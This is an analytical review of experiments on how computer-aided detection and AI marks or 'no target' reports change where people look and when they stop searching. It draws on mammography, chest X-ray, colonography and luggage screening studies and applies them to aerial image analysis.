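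Another result is consistent with some participants judging the contents of the box instead of the real mass. After answering "present", participants said whether the mass was cancerous or benign. When the box was elsewhere, they correctly identified 60% of the cancers and 70% of the benign masses, compared with 74% of each when there was no box. Judging the contents of the box would reduce accuracy for both kinds. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people assumed any mass outside the box was benign, but that assumption should have made them better at identifying benign masses there.

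In the harder task, the aid cut the overall miss rate for cancers from 20% to about 10%, while false alarms rose from 13% of healthy images to about 36%. The two figures in each comparison again come from different groups, but they suggest that the aid made people much more willing to answer "present".

### What the mammogram response times add

The response times give some evidence against a strict fixed-time account, because people spent longer on images with false boxes. When they looked for one known cancer at 2% prevalence, they took an average of 748 milliseconds to answer "absent" correctly if the image had a false box and 669 milliseconds if it had none. When half the images contained a cancer, the averages were 1,033 and 872 milliseconds.

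The extra time may not have covered the whole inspection, though. It was 79 milliseconds at low prevalence and 161 at high prevalence, both shorter than a typical fixation. If people gave each false box one additional fixation, they must have spent less time looking elsewhere. In the task with eight possible masses, false boxes did not significantly change how long people took to answer "absent", which is more consistent with a fixed total time. Without gaze recordings, we can't tell where people were looking in either task.

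"Absent" answers were also faster with the aid than in the separate experiment without it, where they took 932 milliseconds at low prevalence. The aid may have shortened the search, but practice could equally explain the difference, because the people with the aid had searched many more images.

These searches took only two thirds of a second, enough time for a person to make two or three fixations and press a key. An analyst may spend minutes on an aerial photograph, so one unnecessary look at a false mark would take up a much smaller share of the search. But a large photograph could contain dozens of false marks. Their effect would depend on how many there were, how long each took to dismiss, and whether the analyst had a deadline.

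### Marks on request and marks after a first look

If marks do harm by attracting gaze at the start, showing them later should help. Kunar tested this with mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. The aid again marked 60% of the cancers. Each participant searched 1,000 images with marks shown from the start and 1,000 with marks shown later.

In one experiment, participants first answered "present" or "absent" without marks, and could then ask to see the aid's output and change their answer. They asked for it on only 34% of the images, and were not significantly more likely to ask when there was a cancer. They missed more cancers in this condition than when the marks were there from the start (32% compared with 26%), but made fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

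Much of the difference in misses came from cancers that the aid had marked correctly, because people often never saw the mark. When they asked for the output, their miss rate was not significantly different from the rate when marks were shown from the start. These results don't contradict those of Drew and colleagues, because people used the two aids differently. With Drew and colleagues' aid, they chose a place to ask about, whereas here they asked about the whole image after giving an answer.

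In Kunar's other experiment, the aid's output always appeared after participants had given a first answer, and they then had to answer again. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were there from the start, with no significant difference in false alarms. The improvement came from images with a mark in the wrong place. Timing made no detectable difference for cancers in images with no mark. When the mark was on the cancer, participants missed more with delayed marks (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they were reluctant to change their first answer.

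We would expect this pattern if early marks draw gaze away from unmarked cancers. In an image without marks, nothing draws the gaze, so delaying the aid's output should make no difference. Kunar instead suggests that people saw a mark, assumed that the aid had found something they had missed, and changed their answer to "present". They took 1,253 milliseconds over their first answer and only 519 over their second, which leaves little time for a new search.

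If so, some of the improvement is not real. The mark was in the wrong place, so a person who switched to "present" because of it had still not found the cancer. The answer would count as a hit, but a doctor following it up would examine healthy tissue. Delaying the marks did not improve people's overall ability to tell images with a cancer from images without one (d′), which supports this interpretation. Kunar recommends that future experiments ask people to click on the cancer, which would show whether they had found it.

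People may also search less thoroughly at first if they know that marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, using non-experts and a search task modelled on breast screening. Kunar reports that their gaze recordings showed people looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when they searched with no aid.

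Kunar sees her results as evidence against such a safety-net effect, because people missed fewer cancers when the marks appeared after a first look. However, she compared delayed marks with marks from the start, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared a first look before marks with an unaided search. Both findings could be right, because people could search less thoroughly in a first look than in an unaided search, yet still search unmarked regions more thoroughly than they would with marks from the start.

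## What gaze recordings show when radiologists use AI

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or volunteers using simulated aids. Radiologists have years of practice with one kind of image, and current AI can be far more accurate than those aids, so radiologists might be less likely to miss what an aid doesn't mark. But people also have good reason to rely on an aid that is almost always right.

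### Early evidence from virtual flights through the colon

In 2015 Emma Helbren, Steve Halligan and colleagues tracked readers' eyes as they viewed CT colonography, in which software turns a CT scan into a virtual flight through the colon. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015), 42 readers, 17 of them experienced, watched recordings of 15 flights with and without marks from computer-aided detection software. Each flight contained one polyp, a growth on the colon wall.

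Readers identified the polyp 87% of the time with marks and 74% without. With marks, their eyes also started to follow it after 0.48 seconds instead of 0.58. Marks held the gaze of inexperienced readers for longer, and the researchers warned that the marks could be a major distraction, especially for this group.

The study did not test whether readers would miss an unmarked polyp while looking at a marked one. That risk may be greater in a fly-through than in a still image because, as Halligan pointed out, readers can no longer find a polyp once it has left the screen. The same should be true of video from a moving aircraft. The recording set the pace, so the study offers little evidence about whether marks make people stop searching sooner.

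Klein and colleagues found some evidence that automated aids change how people search images. People in their study performed better, moved their eyes less and searched for less time when they had an aid. However, Gommers (2026) notes in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* that the early eye-tracking studies mostly tested older aids or people who were not radiologists.

### Less of the breast, more of the lesion

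*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* tested 12 Dutch radiologists with commercial AI. They typically read 11,000 screening examinations a year. Each read 150 examinations for the study, half of which showed a cancer. The AI's risk category for the examination appeared immediately, but radiologists had to click a button to see its marks and their scores.

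| | Without AI | With AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
| Time to first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| Hit rate | 81.7% | 87.2% | No (narrowly) |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |

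The area under the curve is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen examination with cancer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. All 12 radiologists improved by this measure.

Coverage fell by about a seventh when the researchers measured it using circles with a radius of 2.5 degrees. In the first laboratory experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, however, coverage fell only with smaller circles.

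These figures show that fixations were less spread out with AI. They don't quite support Gommers and colleagues' conclusion that the rest of the breast got less time, because the average reading lasted 1.4 seconds longer with AI. The extra second spent on the lesion need not have reduced the time spent elsewhere.

The marks also did not bring the radiologists to the lesion any sooner, whereas people in the laboratory reached a marked letter after about half a second. The researchers, whom Hall (2025) quotes in *Mammography Study*, attribute this to radiologists starting with their usual search and turning to the marked regions only after clicking the button. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that the radiologists looked at more of the breast before switching on the marks than afterwards. This fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence that the marks narrowed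 their search, because someone who has already looked over an image has less left to inspect.

The risk category might have reduced coverage even without the marks. In an example from AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, one radiologist covered 12.3% of the breast without AI and 9.2% with it, on a healthy examination that the AI rated as low risk. The researchers chose this example as an illustration, so it can't show how often coverage fell.

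### Efficient search or dependence

The most favourable reading is that AI let the radiologists skip tissue that did not need inspecting. If skipping it had done harm, we would expect them to find fewer of the cancers that the AI considered less suspicious. The published counts let us check this. The AI rated 59 of the 75 cancer examinations as very high risk, and we can get the results for the other 16 by subtraction:

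| AI's rating of the cancer examination | Recalled without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Very high risk (59) | 634 of 708 readings (89.5%) | 677 of 708 (95.6%) |
| Any lower rating (16) | 101 of 192 (53%) | 108 of 192 (56%) |

With AI, the radiologists recalled (called back for further tests) slightly more of the women whose cancers the AI had rated lower, so detection did not fall overall on these examinations. But the AI may have marked many of these lesions with a middling score rather than missed them, and such a mark still draws attention to the right place.

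The average also does not show that recalls fell sharply for at least one woman with cancer. Eight of the 12 radiologists recalled this 50-year-old when they read without AI, but only four did with it. Five changed from recall to no recall, and one changed the other way. The AI had rated her examination as intermediate risk. In another cancer case, which the AI rated as very high risk, recalls rose from four to nine.

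Those five changed decisions are consistent with radiologists sometimes deferring to the AI. They don't show that dependence was growing, because each radiologist had only one session with AI. Researchers would have to measure coverage repeatedly over months of use to find out whether radiologists gradually search less.

Depending more on the AI would have improved the radiologists' accuracy in this study, because the AI alone had an area under the curve of 0.99, higher than that of the radiologists using it. As AuntMinnie reports, Wolfe remarked in an editorial that the readers "could have had more faith in this AI". But the AI made so few serious errors on these images that the radiologists had few chances to be misled, so the study is a poor test of how much harm dependence can do.

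Wolfe's other concern was that cancers were far more common in the study than in real screening. He noted that if AI removed half of the screening examinations as normal, prevalence among the rest would only double, to 0.8%, and he wondered whether readers would behave as if prevalence were much higher. Radiologists might instead learn to pass over low-risk examinations quickly, because nearly all examinations in a clinic are normal and many would carry a low-risk label. The fall in coverage might be larger or smaller in practice than in the study.

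In *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus*, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the AI rated as low risk and more on those it rated as medium-high, which left average reading time unchanged. The AI may therefore have shortened some searches.

The same article reports no significant change in the proportions of search, recognition and decision errors. Radiologists missed 165 cancers without AI and 115 with it, enough to detect a very large shift in these proportions. But the AI had detected most of those cancers, so the result is weak evidence of how radiologists miss unmarked ones.

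The same fall in coverage might cause an analyst of aerial images to miss more. Radiologists see each breast from two angles, so they may notice a lesion in one view after overlooking it in the other, whereas a truck usually appears only once.

### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham chose the examinations in *Automation bias in action* to include enough AI mistakes to measure the harm they cause. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 examinations without AI and read them again with AI six weeks later. The researchers published the full study in *Radiology* in July 2026.

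| Type of examination | Number | Median share recalled without AI | Median share recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI missed | 14 | 71% | 39% |
| No cancer, but a false mark | 14 | 79% | 61% |
| Cancer that the AI marked | 26 | – | – |
| No cancer and no mark | 6 | – | – |

The median reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers without AI but only five or six with it. These readers were experienced professionals, unlike the students who searched for a letter T.

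The readers handled false marks better, recalling fewer of the healthy women whose images had one when they used AI than when they didn't. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy examination on which the AI put three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers recalled the woman when they read without AI, and two did with it. They may have taken the low scores to mean that the marked areas were harmless.

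But the readers may have adopted a stricter criterion in the second round, since they recalled fewer women in both groups. This probably explains only part of the result, because recalls fell by 32 percentage points on the missed cancers and by 18 on the healthy examinations. The recall rate on the 26 cancers that the AI marked would help test this, because a general shift in criterion could not explain a rise there alongside the fall on the missed cancers.

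The test differed from ordinary screening in both the prevalence of cancer and the rate of AI errors. Two thirds of the 60 examinations showed a cancer, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60. The fall from 71% to 39% therefore estimates what happens when the AI misses a cancer, but not how often it misses one in ordinary screening. The readers were also new to AI, and the study used only one vendor's system, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

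For a rough idea of how much such mistakes matter, we can combine this loss with the gain in the Dutch study. There, AI raised the hit rate by about 6 points on cancers it rated as very high risk. If x is the share of cancers that an AI misses, the gain and the loss balance when:

6 × (1 − x) = 32 × x

This gives x = 6 ÷ 38, or about 16%. By this estimate, readers would find more cancers with an AI that misses one in ten, but fewer with one that misses one in five. The two studies used different systems, readers and images, so the estimate only shows why AI can help readers overall even if they do much worse on the cancers it misses.

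### Did the readers look at the missed cancers?

Taib and colleagues found much smaller changes in gaze than in recalls. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading.

Average fixation length also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, but accounts of the study disagree about where. AuntMinnie reports the fall for missed cancers. In their abstract, the researchers report it for examinations with false marks, and Hall quotes them describing a "quicker, more superficial review" of those marks. The shorter fixations are therefore not evidence that readers looked less carefully at the cancers they missed.

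Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the gaze data "explained the mechanism" of the loss, which was that readers looked less at the cancers because the AI's output reassured them. Hall quotes the researchers, who similarly attribute the undetected lesions to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". The figures don't establish this. If the hit rate had fallen in proportion to the fixation rate, it would have dropped from 71% to about 66%.

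In 100 readings of 25 seconds each, readers would make about 75 fewer fixations, or a little over two for each of the 32 additional misses. The lost fixations could account for all the additional misses if they were exactly the ones that would have landed on the cancers, but it is hard to see why readers would drop those and keep nearly all the others.

Readers could also have moved their gaze away from the cancers without making fewer fixations. Ten fixations on a false mark count the same as ten on the surrounding tissue, so fixations per second can't reveal the kind of shift that the laboratory experiments suggest.

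It is also unclear which fixations the rate includes. The readers in the Nottingham study made fewer than one fixation every two seconds, while people usually make three or four per second. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, recorded about 2.2 per second from dentists checking X-rays for tooth decay. At about half a second each, the fixations in the Nottingham study would fill only about a quarter of the reading time.

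The rate could be this low for at least two reasons. The software may have counted only unusually long pauses anywhere on the image, in which case the rate does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. Or it may have counted only fixations in selected areas, which would fit AuntMinnie's description of the cameras as recording gaze "over specific image areas". If those areas were the cancers, readers looked at them almost as often with AI as without, and in most of the extra misses they looked at the cancer and then deferred to the AI.

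Gaze changed only slightly, so deference to the AI could plausibly explain much of the loss. Confirming this would require knowing how long radiologists looked at each missed cancer in both rounds.

The researchers reported that fixation behaviour changed only when the AI was wrong. This is some evidence that the AI's mistakes caused the changes, because practice with the task should have affected all the examinations. However, only six examinations were healthy and unmarked, too few to show whether people search differently when the AI correctly marks nothing.

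Median reading time rose from 25 seconds on examinations with no marks to 34 seconds on those with four or more. Checking marks may take extra time, but the AI also tends to mark images that look suspicious, and readers would probably spend longer on those anyway. These times alone don't show that the lack of marks made anyone finish early. That would require a comparison with the same images read without AI.

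The dentists in the study by Castner and colleagues could switch the AI on and off, and how they used it had little effect on their gaze. They had it on for about a quarter of the viewing time and typically first turned it on more than 40% of the way through. The rate and length of their fixations did not change significantly. They did spend more of their time looking at the panels around the X-ray (8.4% compared with 4.9%), so an aid can also draw gaze away from the image.

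### When coverage rose instead

In a pilot study, Matsumoto and colleagues found that three radiologists looked at more of the lungs when chest X-rays had simulated boxes on them. The radiologists read the X-rays with the boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. The main gaze analysis used only X-rays with a correctly marked lesion. With boxes, the radiologists looked at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

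The researchers describe this as finding the lesion fast and then verifying it thoroughly, and suggest that the effect of marks depends on the type of image. The order of the sessions offers another explanation for why the studies disagree. None of them had half the readers start with the aid and the other half without it, and in all three people looked less in the second session:

| Study | First session | Second session | Change from first to second |
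|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | No AI | AI | Coverage fell from 11.1% to 9.5% |
| Taib and colleagues | No AI | AI | Fixation rate fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second on cancers the AI missed |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | Boxes | No boxes | Coverage fell by 10.5 points on X-rays with a correct box in the first session |

People who have practised a task or seen the images before may search less widely, with or without an aid. The Dutch radiologists had a gap of at least 52 days between readings, which would help them forget individual images but not the task. Practice could therefore explain some or all of the fall in coverage with AI. It is less likely to explain why they spent longer on lesions with marks, because this happened both in the Dutch study, where the aid came second, and in the chest X-ray study, where it came first. There is therefore better evidence that marks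 hold people's gaze on marked places than that they reduce coverage of everything else.

Order could also have affected accuracy. The Dutch radiologists may have done better with AI partly because they had already practised. Practice should have helped the Nottingham readers too, yet they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed, so practice cannot easily explain that drop.

The chest X-ray study also recorded how many unmarked lesions each radiologist found, although it did not analyse gaze on those images in the same way. We can work out the totals from the published hit rates:

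| Radiologist | Unmarked lesions found in the session with boxes (of 24) | Same lesions found in the session without boxes | Median lung coverage with boxes | Median lung coverage without boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 14 | 85.5% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 52.9% | 46.8% |
| 3 | 13 | 11 | 73.9% | 62.4% |

The coverage figures are for the 96 correctly marked lesions. In the session with boxes, Radiologist 2 found 95 of these but almost none of the unmarked lesions, and reported a lesion on 10 of the 12 healthy X-rays with a false box. This radiologist's answers nearly always matched the boxes, although the researchers had told all three radiologists that the aid was only 80% accurate. The other two found slightly more unmarked lesions in this session than in the one without boxes.

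All three radiologists looked at more of the lungs when boxes were shown, so we couldn't have predicted from their coverage of the marked images that one of them would miss nearly everything the aid left unmarked. The group's average performance would also have hidden how differently they behaved. Three radiologists are too few to estimate how common such strong reliance is, and this one might not have relied so strongly on a real aid that made visible mistakes.

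## Whether a "no target" report makes people stop sooner

Unlike a mark, a "no target" report doesn't draw gaze to a particular place, but it could still shorten the search because people search less when they think a target is unlikely. If the aid is accurate, searching less is reasonable, at least to some extent.

### How much a negative report should reassure

Suppose an analyst has 1,000 aerial images, of which 100 contain a truck. An aid catches 90% of the trucks and raises a false alarm on 10% of the empty images:

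| | Aid reports a truck | Aid reports nothing | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No truck | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Chance of a truck | 50% | 1.2% | 10% |

When the aid reports nothing, the chance of a truck falls from 10% to 1.2% (10 ÷ 820).

By Fanshawe's rule, if the probability of a target starts at p and the searcher stops once it has fallen to s, the share of the image to search is:

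(p − s) ÷ (p × (1 − s))

With a stopping level of 1%, the analyst should search 91% of an image without an aid but only 18% after a negative report. With a stopping level of 5%, the analyst should not search the image at all after a negative report.

The right amount of searching depends heavily on the aid:

| Aid | Chance of a truck after a negative report | Share of the image to search (1% stopping level) |
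|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10% | 91% |
| Catches 60%, false alarms on 10% | 4.7% | 80% |
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 40% | 1.8% | 45% |
| Catches 90%, false alarms on 10% | 1.2% | 18% |
| Catches 99%, false alarms on 10% | 0.1% | 0% |

An aid that misses 40% of trucks barely justifies a shorter search. Near the probability at which people should stop searching, a small difference has a large effect. The share of the image worth searching more than doubles when the chance that a truck is present after a "no target" report rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. Nobody could learn an aid's accuracy that precisely from experience, because at 1.2% only one in every 82 images reported as "no target" contains a truck.

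Human-factors researchers distinguish trust in an aid's alarms from trust in its silence. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains Joachim Meyer's terms for the two. Compliance is the operator's state when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the state when it is silent and all seems well. False alarms should mainly weaken compliance, since quadrupling them in the table raises the chance that a truck is present after a negative report only from 1.2% to 1.8%. But people may not keep the two kinds of trust so separate.

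### When a shorter search is too short

Fanshawe's rule leaves open what the stopping level should be, which depends on the cost of a miss and the cost of time. Suppose a full search takes the analyst 24 seconds and finds 80% of trucks:

| Images searched in full | Total time | Trucks found | Time per truck found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, without an aid | 6 h 40 min | 80 | 5 min |
| The 820 with a negative report | 5 h 28 min | 8 | 41 min |
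| The same 820, if the analyst finds only 30% of the trucks the aid misses | 5 h 28 min | 3 | 1 h 49 min |

A reduction in search is excessive when the harm from the targets missed as a result outweighs the time saved. If missing a truck is as bad as losing 20 minutes of the analyst's time, it makes sense to search every image when there is no aid, but to skip images in which an aid reports no target. If missing a truck is as bad as losing a day's work, the analyst should search those images too.

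In the last row, the aid and the analyst tend to miss the same trucks, so searching after a negative report finds fewer trucks and there is less to lose by stopping early. The aid may instead miss trucks that are obvious to a person, such as a model that was missing from its training images. A three-second look at each of the 820 images, 41 minutes in total, might then find nearly all ten trucks. It would be sensible to stop early in that case, but a mistake to skip the images altogether.

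By this accounting, there is little reason to stop halfway through an image where a truck is equally likely to be anywhere. After a negative report, each of 12 equal sectors has about a 0.1% chance of containing a truck. If the analyst finds nothing in the first 11, the last still has about a 0.1% chance, because all the remaining probability is in that sector. So if the first sector was worth searching, the last one is too. Stopping partway makes sense when some places are more likely than others to contain a truck. For example, the analyst could check the roads and the tree cover where the aid is known to fail, then skip the open fields.

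### How the report could lead to earlier stopping

In models of quitting, a negative report could lower the threshold for answering "absent" or speed up the signal that rises towards it. It could also make the searcher demand more evidence before calling something a target. Or each report might have no immediate effect, while a long run of correct ones gradually teaches the searcher to give up sooner. These possibilities predict different results:

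| Effect of negative reports | Time to answer "absent" | Coverage | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower starting threshold | Shorter from the outset | Lower | Mostly search errors |
| Faster quitting signal | Shorter from the outset | Lower | Mostly search errors |
| Stricter criterion | About the same | About the same | Recognition and decision errors |
| Gradual learning | Normal at first, then shorter | Falls during the session | Search errors, mostly late in the session |

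A lower threshold and a faster signal are hard to tell apart, because halving the threshold and doubling the signal's speed both halve the average search time. But if the signal's random fluctuation stays the same, halving the threshold makes search times about 40% more variable relative to their average, while doubling the speed makes them about 30% less variable. Researchers would need many searches per person to detect this difference.

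Even a large change in the urge to quit may shorten searches only moderately. In a 12-item example of Moran and colleagues' competition model, the searcher checked 8.5 items on average. If a "no target" report doubled the growth of the quit weight, the average would fall to 7.0.

Gradual learning could do more damage. Suppose the analyst keeps a separate quitting threshold for images that the aid has passed, and adjusts it by the update rule in Guided Search 6. If one in every 82 of these images contains a truck, correct "absent" answers on the other 81 lower the threshold by 81 steps. A miss raises it by 62.5 steps if we use the figure for 10% prevalence and an 8% error goal, so the threshold keeps falling even if the analyst misses every truck. To stop the decline, the analyst would have to raise the threshold by more after each miss on these images. If nobody reports the misses, the rule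 never raises the threshold.

Researchers can test these predictions on empty images. Searchers can't tell a correct "no target" report from an incorrect one, so how much they search an empty image shows how much they would search an image whose target the automated aid had missed.

### Luggage screening with a "no threat" message

In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, novices viewed X-rays of bags through a small movable window. An aid classified each bag as a whole, without showing where a weapon might be. A green or red circle appeared for half a second before each bag. A frame of the same colour then surrounded the image, with "no threat" or "threat item" written beside it in German.

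The researchers analysed data from 45 people, who each searched 240 bags, half of them with the aid. Some people had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. Half of the bags contained a gun or a knife. In each block of 60 bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon, so it was right 85% of the time. It put a green frame, meaning "no threat", around 23 bags, only one of which held a weapon. A bag with a green frame therefore had about a 4% chance of containing a weapon, compared with 50% for all bags.

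With the aid, people answered "absent" slightly sooner and uncovered slightly less of the bags that held no weapon. Correct answers took 2.83 seconds longer for weapon-free bags than for bags with a weapon when people had no aid, and 2.30 seconds longer when they had it. The difference in the area uncovered fell from 22 percentage points without the aid to 18 with it.

Across all the bags, the aid had no significant effect on search time or on how much of the image people uncovered. If it did not change searches of bags with a weapon, it shortened searches of the other bags by about half a second and reduced the share of the image uncovered by about four percentage points. If it increased both measures for bags with a weapon by as much as it reduced them for the others, both reductions were half that size. For comparison, people took 5.3 seconds on average to answer "absent" correctly, and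 uncovered 47% of the image when there was no weapon.

These averages combine weapon-free bags with a green frame (22 in each block) and those with a red one (eight). If only the green frames shortened searches, their effect was about a third larger than the averages suggest, and if the red frames also lengthened searches, it was larger still. Even so, people seem to have reacted to the green frames much less than they could have, given how rarely one surrounded a weapon. They were warned that the aid could make both kinds of mistake but weren't told how accurate it was.

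Another weakness of the coverage figures is that they include false alarms, which end a search early and rose from about 13% of weapon-free bags to about 17% with the aid. But the response times come only from correct answers, so false alarms can't explain why people answered "absent" sooner. The aid did not significantly change how fast people uncovered the image, which suggests that they searched at the usual pace and stopped earlier.

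People found about 90% of the weapons both with and without the aid, so the shorter searches did not noticeably increase misses. However, the aid itself missed only two weapons per person, both near the end of a block. Across the whole experiment it missed 90 and detected about 2,600, so the overall hit rate would hardly change even if people found far fewer of the 90 it missed. Accuracy across all bags fell slightly with the aid, from 88.3% to 86.3%, because of the extra false alarms.

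### Whether time pressure makes people rely on the aid

Time pressure reduced searching more clearly than the aid did. People with 5 seconds per bag uncovered the image faster than those with 10 seconds, but stopped after seeing less of the weapon-free bags. They were 83.7% accurate, compared with 90.4% for those with 10 seconds. They also needed more evidence before reporting a weapon, so time pressure appears to have affected both the search and the decision.

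Rieger and colleagues did not detect greater dependence on the aid under time pressure. People with 5 seconds would have been right slightly more often if they had copied an aid that was 85% accurate. Rieger and Manzey (2020) point out that people working with such aids often do worse than the aid alone would. In earlier experiments by Stephen Rice and colleagues, people did rely more on an aid under time pressure, but the time limits were much tighter.

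The experiment also tested the effect of learning where weapons usually appear. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. People found 90.6% of the weapons there and 88.3% of those elsewhere, but this difference appeared only with the 5-second limit, where it was 4.8 percentage points. They found weapons in the usual quarter 0.37 seconds sooner and uncovered less of the image before finding them (26.1% compared with 29.9%).

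So people seem to check the likely places first, and they miss more weapons in unlikely places when time runs short. A negative report that made people stop early could also make them miss these weapons, but there was no sign of that here, since the advantage of the usual quarter was not detectably larger with the aid.

Moving a mouse takes more effort than moving the eyes, so people have more to gain from stopping early. Real screeners also see far fewer weapons. After a negative report from an equally sensitive aid, they would have even less reason to search, and they would go much longer without seeing the aid make a serious mistake.

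An aid's reliability seems to affect when people stop searching. In the letter search by Moher and colleagues, people answered "absent" sooner when the red circles were fairly reliable. For them, a false mark served as a weak "no target" report about the rest of the display.

### Silence compared with "Cancer Absent"

Patterson and Kunar expected an explicit negative message to do more harm than silence, because people who see no recommendation might search the mammogram more fully. Their four experiments had a total of 152 student volunteers and differed only in the messages:

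| Experiment | Message on flagged images | Message on the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

People missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message. As Patterson and Kunar had predicted, the gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers was also larger with explicit negative messages than with silence. It was larger with the definite wording, too. Experiment 1, which combined "Cancer Present" with silence, produced the fewest misses, and they recommend testing that combination in clinics.

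Experiment 2 did not fit the general pattern. People missed more of the cancers labelled "Cancer Likely" than of the cancers with no message. The researchers considered whether the tentative wording had made people doubt the aid, but Experiment 4 used the same wording without this result, and they have no good explanation. This weakens the comparison between explicit messages and no message, because half of the no-message data came from Experiment 2.

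A stricter criterion for answering "present" can explain part of the effect, even if people search for just as long. People were much less willing to answer "present" on unflagged images than on flagged ones, and this difference was larger when every image carried a message.

But a stricter criterion alone should also reduce false alarms on images with a negative message. Patterson and Kunar found no sign that explicit messages changed false alarms, either overall or on unflagged images. We would expect more misses without fewer false alarms if people stopped before they reached the cancer. The evidence for this is thin, since false alarms on unflagged images may have been too rare for a further drop to show. The researchers analysed errors but not response times, which would have tested early stopping more directly.

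The experiments also had no condition without an aid. They show that an explicit "absent" message is riskier than no message from the aid, but not whether getting no message is riskier than having no aid. People received no feedback during the main task, so they could learn about the aid's mistakes only from the practice images and from cancers they noticed themselves.

An aid for aerial images could show nothing when it finds no target, instead of reporting "no target". The person would still need a way to tell that the aid had run, because a broken aid would also show nothing.

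### Searching less because the aid will check later

People can also stop early because they know a report is still to come. Du-Crow and colleagues tested this safety-net effect with 52 non-experts, who searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcifications, once without an aid and once with marks that appeared after a first look. The researchers recorded the gaze of 48 participants.

On average, people covered less of the image in their first look when marks were to follow. The average drop was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes were normally distributed, roughly four in five people covered less.

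The marks had not yet appeared, so nothing in the image could have caused this. It is consistent with people starting with a lower threshold because they knew they could still correct a mistake. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens after the marks appear.

Suppose a person finds 70 of 100 targets on a hurried first look instead of 80, and the aid marks 90% of the targets they overlook. If they accept every correct mark but look nowhere else, they miss three targets instead of two. That is still far fewer than the 20 they would miss in an unhurried search without the aid. But if the aid marks only half of the overlooked targets, hurrying leads to five extra misses per 100 targets and may save only a few seconds per image.

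The lower coverage did no detectable harm in the experiment. People found significantly more of the marked targets with the aid than without it, and their detection of unmarked targets did not differ significantly. They may have made up for the hurried first look when they searched again with the marks, or they may have skipped places that were unlikely to contain a target. A small loss could also have gone undetected. The study is therefore good evidence that people search less when they expect help, but much weaker evidence about whether they miss more targets as a result.

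### Timing radiologists when AI finds nothing

The best evidence from everyday work comes from a Korean hospital whose AI analysed every chest X-ray. Shin, Han and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, timed 11 experienced radiologists on 18,680 X-rays. The system showed the AI's results for two months and hid them for another two. Because the AI had scored the X-rays in both periods, the researchers could compare images on which it found nothing with similar images whose results the radiologists couldn't see:

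| AI's result | Average reading time, result hidden | Average reading time, result shown |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| Abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

When the AI found nothing, seeing its result cut reading time by 2.2 seconds, or about 17%. When it found something, reading time did not change significantly. We would expect this if negative reports make people stop sooner.

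Reading time also rose more steeply with the AI's suspicion score when radiologists could see it. Each additional point on the 0-to-100 scale went with 0.06 seconds of extra reading time when the score was hidden and 0.09 seconds when it was visible. Shin and colleagues mention a similar pattern in a mammography study by Pacilè and colleagues, where AI shortened readings of low-scoring images and lengthened those of high-scoring ones.

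However, the radiologists were not assigned X-rays at random. A smaller share of the X-rays was abnormal in the period with AI (37.4% compared with 44.5%), and the researchers suspect that radiologists used the scores in their worklist to pick easy cases. Separating the X-rays by the AI's result removes only part of this problem, because those on which the AI found nothing can still differ in difficulty.

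The study also timed radiologists from opening the X-ray to transcribing the report. Those who felt reassured may have searched for less time, or they may have searched as usual and written "normal" with less hesitation. The study didn't record their gaze or the cancers they missed, so it can't show whether they cut their reading time too much.

Radiologists read X-rays without a finding 5.3 seconds faster than those with one when the AI's results were hidden, and 7.8 seconds faster when the results were visible. About two thirds of the 7.8-second difference therefore came from the images and not from the report, so a comparison using only the readings with visible results would overstate the report's effect.

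In the much larger screening study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. It was technically impossible to time the readings without AI, so here too the difference may largely reflect that the mammograms tagged as normal were easier to read.

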